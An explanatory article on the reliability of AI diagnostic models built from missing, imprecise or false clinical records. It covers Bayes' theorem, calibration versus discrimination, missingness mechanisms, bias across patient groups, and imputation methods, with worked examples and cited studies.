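# Reliability of AI diagnostic models built from incomplete, imprecise and partly unreliable clinical data

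## How diagnostic models turn findings into probabilities

An AI diagnostic model is a computer program that uses findings about a patient, such as symptoms, blood results or a scan, to estimate how likely it is that the patient currently has a particular disease. Its output may be a single probability or a ranked list of diseases. General practitioners in the UK already have such models for cancer in their record systems. How far a doctor can trust the output depends heavily on the findings entered, which are seldom complete or exact.

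In *Uncertainty and Decisions in Medical Informatics* (1995), the computer scientist Peter Szolovits called uncertainty "the central, critical fact about medical reasoning." Patients describe their history and symptoms inexactly, clinicians are unsure of what they are seeing, every laboratory result contains some error, and knowledge of how diseases alter the body is incomplete. Doctors must still make definite decisions, such as whether to operate. They cope by waiting for more information or by ordering a cheap, low-risk test before committing to a dangerous treatment. Szolovits proposed probability theory as the starting point for programs that reason under these conditions, partly because it gives a common language for comparing otherwise dissimilar methods, though he acknowledged that the choice was controversial.

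### Bayes' theorem

Bayes' theorem is the rule for revising a probability after a new finding. For example, if 10% of a clinic's patients have a disease, then the prior probability that a patient has it, before anyone knows anything else about them, is 10%. In this example, a certain symptom occurs in 80% of people with the disease and 20% of people without it.

Among 1,000 such patients, 100 have the disease and 80 of those have the symptom. Of the 900 without the disease, 180 also have the symptom. So 260 patients have the symptom, and the probability that one of them has the disease, called the posterior probability, is 80/260, or 31%. Of the 740 patients who truly lack the symptom, 20 have the disease, which gives a posterior probability of 2.7%.

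The same sum is quicker in odds. The likelihood ratio of a finding is how many times more common it is in people with the disease than in people without it, here 80/20 = 4, and

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio.

When the symptom is present, prior odds of 1 to 9 become 4 to 9, which is again a probability of 31%. The absence of the symptom has a likelihood ratio of 20/80, or one quarter, and lowers the same prior odds to 1 to 36.

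Likelihood ratios can also handle evidence that nobody fully trusts. Szolovits borrows an example from Judea Pearl, who developed much of the theory of Bayesian networks, in which a drunken neighbour reports that a burglar alarm is ringing. If we judge the report to be twice as likely when the alarm is ringing as when it isn't, we can use a ratio of 2 without attempting the hopeless task of modelling how drink and noise combine to produce the report. A patient's hazy recollection of a symptom can be treated the same way. If the recollection has a likelihood ratio of 2, it raises the 10% probability to 18%, whereas a certain symptom would raise it to 31%.

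With several findings, one multiplies the ratios, but only if the findings are conditionally independent, meaning that nothing links them except the disease. Two independent symptoms, each with a ratio of 4, together raise a probability of 10% to 64%. If the second symptom is just the first under another name, the correct probability is still 31%, and multiplying by both ratios counts the same evidence twice. Early programs assumed that all findings were conditionally independent and that all the patient's problems had a single cause, an approach the field nicknamed "idiot Bayes". The list of candidate diseases must also be complete, because the probabilities have to add up to 100% even if the patient's actual disease is not on the list.

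### Four families of model

A Bayesian network is a diagram of variables joined by arrows, with a table of probabilities at each variable. Given whatever findings are known, it calculates the probability of anything still unknown by summing over the possible values of the other unknown findings. If nobody has asked about the symptom in the example above, the network multiplies the 31% by the 26% chance that the symptom is present and the 2.7% by the 74% chance that it is absent, then adds the results to get back to 10%. Handzic, Furter and colleagues (2025), in *Multivariable Prediction Model for Suspected Ocular Myasthenia Gravis*, built such a network for a disease that weakens the eye muscles, using data from 89 patients who had undergone an unusually thorough work-up. A doctor enters the patient's age, sex and results from any subset of the tests. In the network's tables, the edrophonium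 test (an injected drug that briefly relieves the weakness) is positive in 92% of patients with the disease and 11% of those without, a likelihood ratio of about 8. Of the patients referred with suspicious symptoms, 56% of the men and 34% of the women had the disease, so a positive test alone implies a probability of roughly 91% for a man and 80% for a woman.

Regression and machine learning on health records start from a fixed list of predictors, the pieces of information a model uses as input. Logistic regression gives each predictor a weight, adds the weights up and converts the total into a probability. The total is a logarithm of odds, so the method resembles multiplying likelihood ratios, except that it sets all the weights together and can therefore discount overlapping findings. Hippisley-Cox and Coupland (2025), in *Development and external validation of prediction algorithms to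 improve early diagnosis*, fitted a regression of this type to the records of 7.46 million adults in England. It estimates the probabilities of 15 types of undiagnosed cancer from age, smoking, family history, existing illnesses and symptoms, and a second version adds blood counts and liver tests. Random forests, which combine the predictions of many decision trees, and neural networks can use the same predictors and find curved relationships and interactions without anyone specifying them beforehand. Some models don't use a fixed list. *Artificial intelligence for early detection of lung cancer in GPs' clinical notes* describes one that works from everything in a general practitioner's files.

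Diagnostic models of the same family can differ considerably in how well they cope with missing data. In *Electronic medical record-based causal network modeling for acute myocardial infarction diagnosis*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) trained several models to recognise heart attacks using 54 variables from 6,001 emergency patients, then tested them with only 12 of those variables. The causal network's accuracy stayed at 79.4%. XGBoost, a popular method that combines decision trees, fell from 80.8% to 57.7%, while a neural network called TabNet fell only from 80.2% to 75.6%. The comparison somewhat favours the causal network, because the 12 variables were the ones its own diagram marked as sufficient. On American records with one variable withheld, it only tied with another tree-based method.

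Image classifiers take in the pixels of a scan or photograph and usually put out a score, which may look like a probability without being one. Larsen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, ran two versions of a commercial program on 117,709 Norwegian screening mammograms. The program rates each examination from 1 to 10. Of the examinations that the newer version rated 10, only 5.5% had a cancer found by screening, or 6.2% including cancers diagnosed between screening rounds. A 10 therefore means that an examination is among roughly the most suspicious tenth, not that cancer is nearly certain. Scores can also change between versions. The same images of one woman's four-millimetre tumour scored 5 with the older version and 10 with the newer.

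Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots, take in ordinary text such as a case description and write text back, typically a list of possible diagnoses with reasons. King and Nori (2025), in *The Path to Medical Superintelligence*, reported that by June 2025 a Microsoft system built on LLMs had correctly diagnosed up to 85% of a set of difficult published cases. An LLM's answer need not contain a probability, but researchers have two ways to get one, both illustrated in *Uncertainty-Aware Calibrated Clinical Text Classification with Large Language Models* (2025). In the first, the prompt lists numbered diagnoses, the model may reply only with a number, and the researchers read off the probability the model computed for that reply. In the second, they ask the model for its best guesses and a percentage for each. *Can LLMs Value the Right Evidence?* (2026) uses a version of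 the first method, rescaling the figures so that the candidate diagnoses add up to 100%. This again assumes that the list is complete, since a disease missing from it receives no probability. Neither method makes the model follow Bayes' theorem, so researchers need to measure whether its percentages match real frequencies.

### Discrimination and calibration

Discrimination is how well a model ranks people with the disease above people without it. The usual measure is the area under the ROC curve (AUROC, also called the c-statistic), which is the proportion of all possible pairs of one sick and one healthy patient in which the model gives the sick patient the higher probability. For example, if a model gives two sick patients 40% and 15%, and three healthy patients 20%, 10% and 5%, it ranks five of the six pairs correctly and one incorrectly (15% against 20%), so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83.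 Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5 on average, and perfect ranking gives 1.

Calibration is the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. If a well-calibrated model assigns a 20% risk to each of 100 patients, about 20 of them should have the disease.

A model can be well calibrated but discriminate poorly, or the reverse. If a model gives every patient at the clinic in the Bayes example a 10% risk, its predictions are calibrated, because 10% of them are ill, but its AUROC is 0.5 because it can't tell sick patients from healthy ones. If it instead gives every sick patient 2% and every healthy one 1%, it ranks them perfectly, but the probabilities are badly wrong. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, make the same point with ADNEX, a model that estimates whether an ovarian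 tumour is malignant. Dividing all its probabilities by 100 would not change the AUROC, but no woman would then reach the 10% risk at which guidance often recommends more extensive surgery.

The unaltered ADNEX model has a milder form of the same fault. Its AUROC was high (0.91) in a group of 894 women, but its probabilities added up to about 350 cancers when the women actually had 434, 23% more than predicted. Van Calster and colleagues distinguish four increasingly strict levels of calibration. The first requires the average prediction to match the overall frequency, which ADNEX failed to achieve in this group. The second also requires the predictions to have the right spread, neither too extreme nor too close together. The third requires predictions to match frequencies at every level of predicted risk, which is what most people mean by calibration. The fourth requires them to match for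 every combination of predictor values, which is unattainable in practice. A model that reaches only the third level can be right on average for patients with a predicted risk of 20%, but too high for the younger ones and too low for the older ones.

Bayes' theorem explains why a model moved to a new setting often loses calibration but keeps its discrimination. If the prior in the example halves to 5% and the symptom's likelihood ratio stays the same, the probability of disease given the symptom falls to 17%, but a model built at the old clinic still gives 31%. It ranks patients exactly as before. Something similar may have happened to the English cancer model. When Hippisley-Cox and Coupland tested it on patients from Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, the AUROC for any cancer in men hardly changed (0.876 to 0.865), but the model predicted too many cancers of every type. Recorded cancer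 was rarer there, at about 1.2% of people against 1.7% in England. Smoking, alcohol and body weight were also recorded less completely, and the published comparison does not separate the two explanations. Researchers who check only the AUROC will miss such failures, and the 2019 article *Calibration* cites several systematic reviews which found that studies assess calibration far less often than discrimination.

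### Three defects and three moments

Clinical data can be missing, imprecise or false. A value is missing when nobody obtained or recorded it. It is imprecise when it is close to the true value but not exact, as with a single blood pressure reading taken after the patient climbed a flight of stairs. It is false when the recorded information is untrue, as when a patient denies a symptom that he has. If the symptom in the Bayes example is unknown, a sound model leaves the probability at 10%. If the patient has the symptom but denies it, the same model lowers the probability to 2.7% when it should be 31%, and its output gives no sign of the error. A record system that stores an unanswered question as "no" can therefore turn a missing value into a false one.

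The effect of a defect also depends on whether it enters while developers build the model, while they test it, or while a clinician uses it. Suppose that doctors forget to note the symptom in a quarter of the patients who have it, whether or not they are ill, and that the model treats every blank as "absent". Of the 1,000 patients, 805 now have a blank, and 40 of those are ill. A model built on these records assigns a risk of 5.0% to "absent", which is correct for these records, so a test on similar records would find no fault. In a clinic where a nurse asks every patient about the symptom, the same model would overstate the risk of symptom-free patients almost twofold, because only 2.7% of them are ill. A model built on that clinic's records and used where doctors forget to note the symptom would understate the risk, assigning 2.7% to a group in which 5.0% are ill.

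*Decision support tools for pancreatic cancer detection* applied existing risk tools to Australian general practice records and found that the tools performed worse than earlier reports had suggested. One tool was designed for a doctor to fill in during a consultation, and the researchers suspect that the records left out many of the symptoms a doctor would have heard about. If so, the result reflects gaps in the records as much as the tool's accuracy. Test results can also mislead when the reference diagnosis, which researchers treat as correct, is wrong, because a model that gives the right diagnosis is then scored as wrong.

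### What "reliable" means

A reliable diagnostic model is accurate on average and calibrated, but these properties describe its performance across groups of patients. It must also be stable, meaning that an individual's predicted probability should not depend on arbitrary choices made in development. *Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models* (Riley, Collins and colleagues, 2025) frames this as the question of how much the predictions would differ if the developers had drawn another sample of the same size from the same population.

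The choice of method can matter just as much. *Prediction models developed using artificial intelligence* (Yusufujiang, Andaur Navarro and colleagues, 2026) compares five types of model built from the same six predictors in 6,087 patients with a suspected blood clot in the leg. Their AUROCs were so similar, from 0.81 to 0.84, that a developer might pick any of them. Yet for one patient, the random forest gave a 3% probability of a clot and the neural network gave 37%. For another, three models gave probabilities below 2%, the threshold at which doctors commonly investigate further, and two gave probabilities above it. Poor calibration in two of the five models explains part of the spread, but even the two plain regression models, which use nearly identical methods, put the second patient on opposite sides of the threshold, at 1.1% and 2.8%.

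The last requirement is that the output should reflect what information the model lacks. A probability of 10% may be the best available estimate after every useful test, or it may be 10% only because nobody has asked about the symptom, in which case it will become 31% or 2.7% depending on the answer. The figure looks the same on a screen in both cases, and an interval around it does not necessarily distinguish them. The interval that Handzic and colleagues display with each probability reflects how precisely the network's tables could be estimated from 89 patients, not how much the next test might change the diagnosis.

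## Why clinical data are missing and what their absence reveals

In the Bayes example, the probability of disease stayed at 10% when nobody had asked about the symptom. That is right only if the reason the answer is missing is unrelated to the disease. The two are often related, because doctors order more tests for patients who worry them, and some patients are too ill to answer questions. Missing data can then raise or lower the probability of disease, as a symptom would.

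### How gaps arise

Many values are missing because no doctor ordered the test. *Prediction Modeling from an EHR-Derived Allostatic Load Index with Informatively Missing Biomarkers* (2026) describes 707 patients at an American hospital, all of whom had a blood pressure reading on record. More than 99% had no result for C-reactive protein, a marker of inflammation. Staff take almost everyone's blood pressure, but a doctor needs a reason to order a C-reactive protein test.

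Sometimes data are missing because the patient cannot supply them, for example when unconscious. *Prediction with Missing Data* (Catoire, Genuer and Proust-Lima, 2026) uses data from 678 adults who came to a trauma centre in Bordeaux after high-speed accidents. For 15.5% of them, the records did not show whether they had a clotting disorder.

Other data are missing from a patient's record because another organisation holds them. In *Develop and validate a fair machine learning model to identify patients*, Lee, Tang and colleagues (2026) compared the records of two American hospital networks with insurance claims, which also cover visits to other providers. On average, the Florida network had recorded about 20% of a patient's visits and the Louisiana network 31%. The Charlson index, a score for serious existing illnesses, was on average 2.24 points too low when the Florida network had less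 than 10% of a patient's visits, and 0.34 points too low when it had at least 80%. A model that treats unrecorded illnesses as absent will therefore rate patients who get their care elsewhere as healthier than they are.

Finally, doctors may never have written the information down. *A narrative review on the validity of electronic health record-based research* gives the example of homelessness. Some doctors are uncomfortable asking about it and others don't think it's worth noting, so a file with no mention of homelessness is poor evidence that the patient has a home. Researchers often can't distinguish an unrecorded event from one that never happened. In *From Manual Search to Artificial Intelligence*, 29.7% of patients with a diagnosis of chronic hives had no recorded prescription for it. They may have gone without treatment, or the database may have lacked their prescriptions.

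### Three missingness mechanisms

Statisticians classify missing data by what determines whether a value is missing, a scheme that dates to Donald Rubin's 1976 work. Let M be the pattern of missing values in a patient's data, O the observed values and U the true values of the missing ones.

Values are missing completely at random if the chance of a gap does not depend on anything about the patient, so that P(M | O, U) = P(M). This happens, for example, when a laboratory technician drops a tube of blood. The remaining results still come from a fair sample of the patients.

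Values are missing at random if the chance of a gap depends only on information that is present: P(M | O, U) = P(M | O). Suppose a clinic measures cholesterol in every patient over 50 and in a random tenth of younger patients. The missing results all belong to younger patients, who tend to have lower cholesterol, so the average of the recorded results is too high for the whole clinic. But among 40-year-olds, patients with and without a result have the same cholesterol on average, so anyone who knows the patients' ages can correct the figure.

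Values are missing not at random if the chance that a value is missing depends on the value itself, even after accounting for all the recorded data. In intensive care, for example, doctors tend to measure lactate, which rises when tissues are short of oxygen, in patients whose circulation seems to be failing. If nobody records what the doctor saw, untested patients will tend to have lower lactate than tested patients whose records otherwise look the same. Researchers can't calculate how much lower from the data alone, because the untested patients' values are missing. For the same reason, they can't confirm from the data alone that values are missing at random.

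Informative missingness concerns what a gap implies about the disease, not about the absent value. A value can be missing at random even when its absence is informative. Suppose that brain injury is the only thing that affects whether accident victims can name their medicines. In training data that include every patient's final diagnosis, the names are missing at random because the diagnosis fully explains the gaps. But to a doctor who doesn't yet know the diagnosis, the same gap is strong evidence of brain injury.

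### What test orders and gaps reveal

In *Biases in electronic health record data*, Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018) measured how much a doctor's decision to order a test reveals about the patient. They used 272 types of laboratory test to predict which of the 669,452 patients treated at two Boston hospitals in one year would be alive three years later. For 233 of the tests (86%), having had the test was a statistically significant predictor, whatever the result. It usually went with lower survival, but for 22 tests, including cholesterol and prostate tests that doctors order at routine check-ups, it went with higher survival.

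They then compared how well a test's result and its timing predicted survival. Timing meant the hour, the day of the week and the interval since the previous test of the same type. They could do this for 210 types of test, using pairs of consecutive tests. For 36 of these types, neither result nor timing improved on a prediction from age, sex and race. For 118 of the other 174 (68%), timing predicted survival better than the result did.

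Patients with a normal white blood cell count at 4 am had a lower survival rate (85.4%) than patients tested at 4 pm whose count was abnormally low (93.0%) or abnormally high (91.4%). Doctors seldom order a blood count in the middle of the night unless the patient is ill. They also seldom repeat a count within a day, and patients who had a normal count within a day of a previous one had a survival rate of only 78.9%.

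Agniel and colleagues got the 68% figure from deliberately simple models that predicted survival rather than a diagnosis. Each model used one type of test and had no information about the patient's diseases or medicines, so the figure does not show that timing is generally more informative than results. Results are more informative than timing when a model has many of them to work with. In *Implicit Bias in Critical Care Data*, Shi, Hubbard and colleagues (2024) predicted whether intensive care patients would die in the next 12 hours. A model that had only the number of measurements and gaps reached an AUROC of 0.76. A model with the measured values reached 0.85, and adding the counts raised this only to 0.86.

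A missing value can be a sign of better or worse health. *Predicting Early Functional Decline from Longitudinal Laboratory and Vital Sign Trajectories* (2026) followed 297,861 Americans, of whom 11.1% developed problems with everyday functioning. Albumin, a blood protein, was missing for 32.1% of those people and 51.4% of the others, so a missing result was a sign of better health, with a likelihood ratio of about 0.6. Among the Bordeaux accident victims, by contrast, information on whether the patient needed oxygen was missing for 32.7% of the severely injured and 13.7% of the rest, a ratio of 2.4. Of the 121 patients without this information, 40% had severe injuries, compared with 18% of the patients for whom it was recorded.

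In Catoire and colleagues' data, a missing oxygen reading was a bad sign, although they had suggested that staff might skip the reading in patients who looked well. A missing clotting history, which they expected in unconscious patients, was barely informative (17.0% against 15.1%). Plausible guesses can be wrong, so developers need to measure what a missing value implies for each predictor.

### Two probabilities for the same patient

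When values are missing, a model can estimate either of two probabilities. The values-only probability, P(D | O), is the probability of disease D given the values that are present. The values-and-gaps probability, P(D | O, M), also takes into account which values are missing. Catoire and colleagues argue that confusing the two has caused apparent contradictions in the statistical literature.

Their example is a model that estimates the risk of brain injury from whether the patient takes anticoagulants, drugs that make bleeding more likely. Patients with a brain injury often can't say what they take. Suppose that 10% of accident victims have a brain injury, and that 60% of those with a brain injury and 10% of those without one can't report their medicines. Suppose also that 20% of those with a brain injury and 10% of those without one take anticoagulants, whether or not they can say so. The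 table shows what the hospital would see in 1,000 patients.

| What the patient reports | Brain injury | No brain injury | Risk of brain injury |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes anticoagulants | 8 | 81 | 9.0% |
| Does not take them | 32 | 729 | 4.2% |
| Cannot report | 60 | 90 | 40% |
| All patients | 100 | 900 | 10% |

For a patient who can't answer, the values-only probability stays at the 10% average because there is no answer to change it, while the values-and-gaps probability is 40%. For patients who do answer, the risk is 4.7% (40 out of 850) before their answers are taken into account. Because being able to answer indicates a lower risk, even patients who report taking anticoagulants have a risk slightly below 10%.

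If the hospital eventually learns each patient's diagnosis, a developer can calculate every values-and-gaps probability in the table by counting the patients in each row, without knowing what the silent patients take. The values-only probability for people on anticoagulants is harder to calculate because it also covers those who couldn't say they take the drugs. Under the assumptions above, 12 of the silent injured patients and 9 of the silent uninjured patients take them, so the probability is 20/110, or 18%. If 30 of the silent injured patients took them instead, the probability would be 38/128, or 30%, but the hospital's records would be identical and the risk for patients who report taking the drugs would still be 9.0%.

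A model can predict the values-and-gaps probability consistently under any missingness mechanism, including missing not at random, because the developer always sees the pattern of gaps together with the values that are present, and never needs to estimate the absent ones. "Consistently" means that the predictions approach the true probabilities as the number of training records grows, if the type of model is flexible enough to represent them. The simplest method fits a separate model to the patients with each pattern of gaps. Estimating the values-only probability generally requires an assumption about the absent values, such as that they are missing at random.

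The guarantee is weaker in a small dataset. Three predictors that may each be missing produce eight possible patterns, and ten produce 1,024. In Bordeaux, two patients had the rarest of the eight patterns. Catoire and colleagues compared separate models for each pattern with a method that fills gaps with estimates and ignores the pattern. They used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for a severe injury, 0 otherwise). The separate models scored 0.165 and the other method 0.228, where lower is better.

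Most of the separate models' advantage came from the 424 patients with no missing data. Predicting a 21.7% chance of severe injury, the overall frequency, for every patient would have scored 0.170. The separate models did only slightly better than this and the other method did much worse, so the comparison is weak evidence for either.

The values-and-gaps probability is also reliable only while the reasons for gaps stay the same. If the hospital started looking up unconscious patients' medicines in pharmacy records, a missing answer would no longer imply a 40% risk. This kind of change is called missingness shift.

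### Building models only on complete or tested patients

The easiest way to deal with gaps is to leave out every patient who has one. In the brain injury example, this removes the 150 patients who couldn't answer. Whatever the missingness mechanism, a model built on the other 850 gives the correct risk for patients who can answer, which is 9.0% for those who take anticoagulants and 4.2% for those who don't. But the model can be wrong for patients who can't answer. If a paramedic finds anticoagulants in an unconscious patient's pocket, the record is now complete, so the model gives 9.0%. The true risk is 57%, because 12 of the 21 patients who take the drugs but couldn't answer have a brain injury.

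Developers also set minimum requirements, such as at least one prescription, to exclude people who get most of their care elsewhere. Weber, Adams and colleagues (2017), in *Biases introduced by filtering electronic health records for patients with "complete data"*, applied every combination of 16 such filters to the records of 12 million patients in seven health systems. Only 35.0% of all patients had a recorded diagnosis, but 90.9% of those with at least one medication did. In a separate insurance database, most filters selected people who were older and more likely to be female. These filters could also exclude many people whose data were complete, since a healthy person may have no prescriptions and still have a complete record.

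Selecting only patients with plenty of data favours sick people. Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues (2014), in *Hidden in plain sight*, examined 10,000 patients who had received anaesthetics. Patients whom anaesthetists had put in class 4, meaning a life-threatening illness, had laboratory results on about five times as many days as the healthy patients in class 1. A model built on patients with many results will therefore start with a prior probability of illness that is too high for everyone else.

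Adding predictors to the model can correct for some of this selection. Delord (2026), in *Non-Invariance in Nested Prediction Models under Selective Predictor Availability*, shows that whether it does depends on what prompted doctors to order the test. Suppose doctors mainly test older patients, and the model includes age. Tested patients are then older than average, but a tested 75-year-old has the same risk as an untested 75-year-old with the same findings, so the model can be right for both. If doctors also respond to something not in the model, such as how ill the patient looks, the tested 75-year-old is likely to be sicker than the untested one. The model then overstates the risk of untested patients.

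Delord measured this error in 11,362 intensive care stays. Doctors had measured lactate within the first day in 50.6% of them. Of these patients, 18.4% died in hospital, compared with 10.3% of the others. A model built only on the tested patients, using routine findings such as age, heart rate and level of consciousness, predicted that 12.3% of the untested patients would die, which was 2 percentage points too high (95% confidence interval 0.8 to 3.2). These findings therefore accounted for about three quarters of the difference in mortality between the two groups.

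Adding lactate to the model, with estimates in place of the missing values, left the error at 2 points. The estimates came from the tested patients, so they had the same bias. Delord proves that this happens whenever the estimates rely only on the model's own predictors.

Delord could detect the problem because hospitals record deaths whether or not anyone has measured lactate. But if the missing test is the one that establishes the diagnosis, developers of diagnostic models don't know which of the untested patients had the disease. Many label untested patients as healthy, which makes a disease look rarer in any group that doctors test less often.

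### Differences between social groups

Chang, Nuppnau and colleagues (2024), in *Racial differences in laboratory testing as a potential mechanism for bias*, compared Black and white patients in two American emergency departments, matching them by age, sex, complaint and urgency score. In Boston, 9.5% of the Black patients and 10.3% of the white patients had a blood culture, which detects bacteria in the blood. Full blood counts were also slightly less common among Black patients (61.3% against 63.0%), but troponin tests, which detect damage to the heart, were more common (19.3% against 17.2%). The results in Michigan were similar. Before matching, the difference in blood counts in Boston was 9.1 percentage points, so most of it was associated with differences in age, sex, complaint and urgency.

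Chang and colleagues did not measure the effect on any model. If infections were equally common in both groups, and the cultures that doctors didn't order were as likely to be positive as those they did order, a developer who labelled untested patients as healthy would find about 8% fewer infections among Black patients. The real effect is probably smaller, because doctors tend not to order cultures they expect to be negative.

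The differences in intensive care are also small and do not all favour the same group. After adjusting for severity of illness, Shi and colleagues found that staff recorded blood pressure 34.2 times in the first day for white patients, 32.8 times for Black patients and 32.4 times for Hispanic patients. Age made more difference to some measurements. Staff took temperatures about 12 times for patients over 65 and fewer than 10 times for those aged 18 to 30. In *Potential source of bias in AI models*, Abu Hussein, Pradhan and colleagues (2025) studied lactate tests in 15,601 patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Black patients were slightly more likely than white patients to be tested on the first day, and women had about 6% fewer repeat tests than men.

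Care received elsewhere can produce larger differences. Lee and colleagues judged a patient's records adequate for research if they covered at least 30% of the patient's visits. In Florida, 17% of Hispanic patients met this standard, compared with 25% of white and 28% of Black patients. In Louisiana, Hispanic patients were the most likely to meet it. The Florida patients had Medicaid, public insurance for people on low incomes, while those in Louisiana had commercial insurance, so a developer can't assume a pattern in one network will hold in another.

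The evidence is mixed on whether these gaps make models less accurate for disadvantaged groups. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning for Identifying Social Determinants of Health* reports a study by Juhn and colleagues of models that predict childhood asthma. Relevant records were missing for 41% of the poorer children and 24% of the better-off ones, and the error rate was 1.35 times as high for the poorest quarter. The missing records explained part of this difference. But *Conceptualizing bias in EHR data* found that models of childhood obesity performed slightly better for Black patients and those on Medicaid than for the whole population.

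Developers can make such comparisons only if they know each patient's group, and that information is also incomplete. According to *Using classification and regression trees (CART) to investigate unknown ethnicity records*, about 15% of emergency care records in England have no valid entry for ethnicity.

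## How models predict when values are missing

Developers have to deal with missing values both in the thousands of old records used to build a model and in a new patient's record when the model is used. Some methods that suit a large dataset are hard to apply to a single patient.

In the accident example, 60 of the 100 patients with a brain injury and 90 of the other 900 can't say whether they take anticoagulants. The table compares the risks of brain injury the methods would give if the hospital used each one both to build the model and to apply it.

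| Method | Takes anticoagulants | Does not take them | Cannot report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual frequency of brain injury | 9.0% | 4.2% | 40% |
| Complete-case analysis | 9.0% | 4.2% | No result |
| Filling in the commonest answer | 9.0% | 10.1% | 10.1% |
| Multiple imputation | 18% | 9.0% | 10% |
| Missing indicator | 9.0% | 4.2% | 40% |
| Pattern sub-models | 9.0% | 4.2% | 40% |

### Complete cases and single imputation

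Complete-case analysis builds the model only from patients with no missing values. The finished model needs a value for every predictor, so it can't give a result for a patient who can't answer a question unless the missing value is filled in some other way. If the hospital's software treats a blank as "no", the model predicts 4.2% for that patient instead of 40%.

Mean imputation replaces a missing number with the average of the recorded ones, or a missing category with the most common one. For a new patient it needs only these stored values. In the example the most common answer is "no", so imputation groups the 150 patients who couldn't answer with the 761 who don't take anticoagulants. Of these 911 people, 92 have a brain injury, so the model predicts a 10.1% risk for all of them. That is more than twice the risk of those who answered "no" and a quarter of the risk of those who couldn't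 answer.

Filling every gap with the same value can work better for a measured quantity. If every missing cholesterol result becomes exactly 5.217, a decision tree can learn that patients with this value differ from everyone else. Catoire and colleagues cite a proof that almost any fixed rule for filling gaps lets a sufficiently flexible model, with enough data, approach the probability of the diagnosis given both the recorded values and which ones are missing. A plain logistic regression can't treat 5.217 separately, because it fits one smooth curve through all the cholesterol values.

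Regression imputation estimates a missing value from the patient's other values. The developer might fit an equation that predicts anticoagulant use from age, and store it with the model for use with new patients. An unconscious 80-year-old would get a higher estimate than an unconscious 25-year-old. If age is missing too, the method needs another equation. Tsvetanova, Sperrin and colleagues (2025), in *Compatibility of Missing Data Handling Methods*, advise that such an equation should never use the diagnosis. A new patient's diagnosis is not yet known, and using the diagnosis in the old records would fill in systematically different values for sick and healthy people, which would make the predictor look more informative than it is.

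In hospital, where staff repeat measurements, a program can also replace a missing value with the patient's last recorded one. This requires an earlier measurement and assumes that the patient has not changed much since. Some models can make predictions without filling in missing values. Gradient-boosted trees, which combine many small decision trees, can send patients with a missing value down whichever branch produced fewer errors in training. They need no extra step for a new patient, and because they treat a blank as a kind of value, they also learn from which values are missing.

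### Multiple imputation

Multiple imputation fills each gap several times with values drawn at random from a plausible range to produce several complete datasets. The developer fits the model to each one and combines the results. The differences between the datasets show how uncertain the filled-in values are, which filling each gap only once would hide. *Developing clinical prediction models*, a step-by-step guide, describes multiple imputation as the usual recommendation for building a model. It also reports simulations by Sisk and colleagues in which single regression imputation performed well, though less consistently.

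The random draws must depend on the diagnosis. If they follow the rates of anticoagulant use among patients who could answer (20% with a brain injury, 10% without), the estimated risk of brain injury for a taker is 18%, the correct values-only probability. If the draws don't depend on the diagnosis, about 10.5% of the patients who couldn't answer are filled in as takers, whether or not they are injured, and the estimated risk is 13.6%. The drug appears less strongly linked to brain injury because the filled-in values are unrelated to the diagnosis.

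This is a problem when a patient arrives unconscious. The imputation model can't estimate which medicines she takes without data on whether she has a brain injury, which is what the hospital is trying to find out.

There are several ways round the problem, each with a drawback. The developer can leave the diagnosis out at every stage and accept the weaker link. Or the program can average the risk across the possible answers, weighted by how common each answer is, a method called marginalisation. In the example, 11% of patients take anticoagulants, so the average risk is 11% × 18% + 89% × 9.0%, or 10%. With many missing predictors, the calculation requires the frequency of every combination of their values.

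Mertens (2026), in *On the use of missing data indicators and pattern submodels*, adds the new patient to the original dataset with the diagnosis left blank, imputes the diagnosis and the missing predictors together, and averages the predictions from 1,000 imputed datasets. A hospital would need the original patients' data and enough computing power to repeat this process for each new patient. Hong, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Imputation Free Deep Survival Prediction with Conditional Variational Autoencoders*, note that the standard R package for multiple imputation doesn't store the equations a hospital would need for a new patient.

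Even when it works perfectly, multiple imputation gives the patient who did not answer a risk of 10%, because it estimates the probability from the values alone and does not use the fact that she did not answer.

### Missing indicators and pattern sub-models

A missing indicator is an extra predictor that equals 1 when a value is missing and 0 when it is present. The developer replaces the missing value with a zero or an average. The program does the same for a new patient, so it needs no other data and no imputation equations. With one predictor, the method reproduces the actual frequencies exactly.

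A simple logistic regression with several predictors gives each missing-value indicator the same weight in every patient. A missing oxygen reading might be worrying in a confused patient and unimportant in an alert one, but the regression can't reflect this difference unless the developer adds terms that combine the indicator with other predictors.

Pattern sub-models, which were part of the Bordeaux comparison, avoid this restriction. Each sub-model covers one pattern of missing values, and the program picks the one that matches the patient's data. Mertens shows that, for logistic regression, a full set of sub-models is equivalent to a single model with missing-value indicators and every possible interaction among the indicators and predictors.

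If no patient in the training data had the new patient's combination of recorded and missing values, there is no sub-model to use. Hong and colleagues used records with 28 laboratory measurements, which allow 268 million combinations. Their 77,175 patients had 9,505 of these, an average of about eight patients per combination. A developer can get larger samples by fitting each sub-model to everyone who has at least the predictors it uses, but this discards the information in which values are missing. In the example, the sub-model for silent patients would use all 1,000 accident victims and give 10%. Catoire and colleagues show that when the gaps are more complicated, this method can give a result that matches neither the values-only nor the values-and-gaps probability.

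Small samples can prevent the models from being fitted. Mertens simulated a logistic regression with three predictors, two of which could be missing. With 200 patients and 10% of values missing, the sub-models failed in at least 997 of 1,000 simulated datasets, and the missing-indicator models failed in more than 900. With 1,000 patients and half the values missing, the missing-indicator models could always be fitted, but the sub-models still failed in 147 or 272 datasets, depending on whether the two predictors tended to be missing together. Fitting fails when everyone missing a particular predictor has the disease, or nobody does, because the best weight is then infinite. Such groups were common because Mertens deliberately chose extreme conditions, in which having the disease changed the odds of a missing value about 400-fold.

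Where Mertens could fit models with missing-value indicators, they had better AUROCs and Brier scores than multiple imputation, but their predictions were further from the patients' true risks. He concludes that the scores are misleading and that multiple imputation, with averaged predictions, is the better method.

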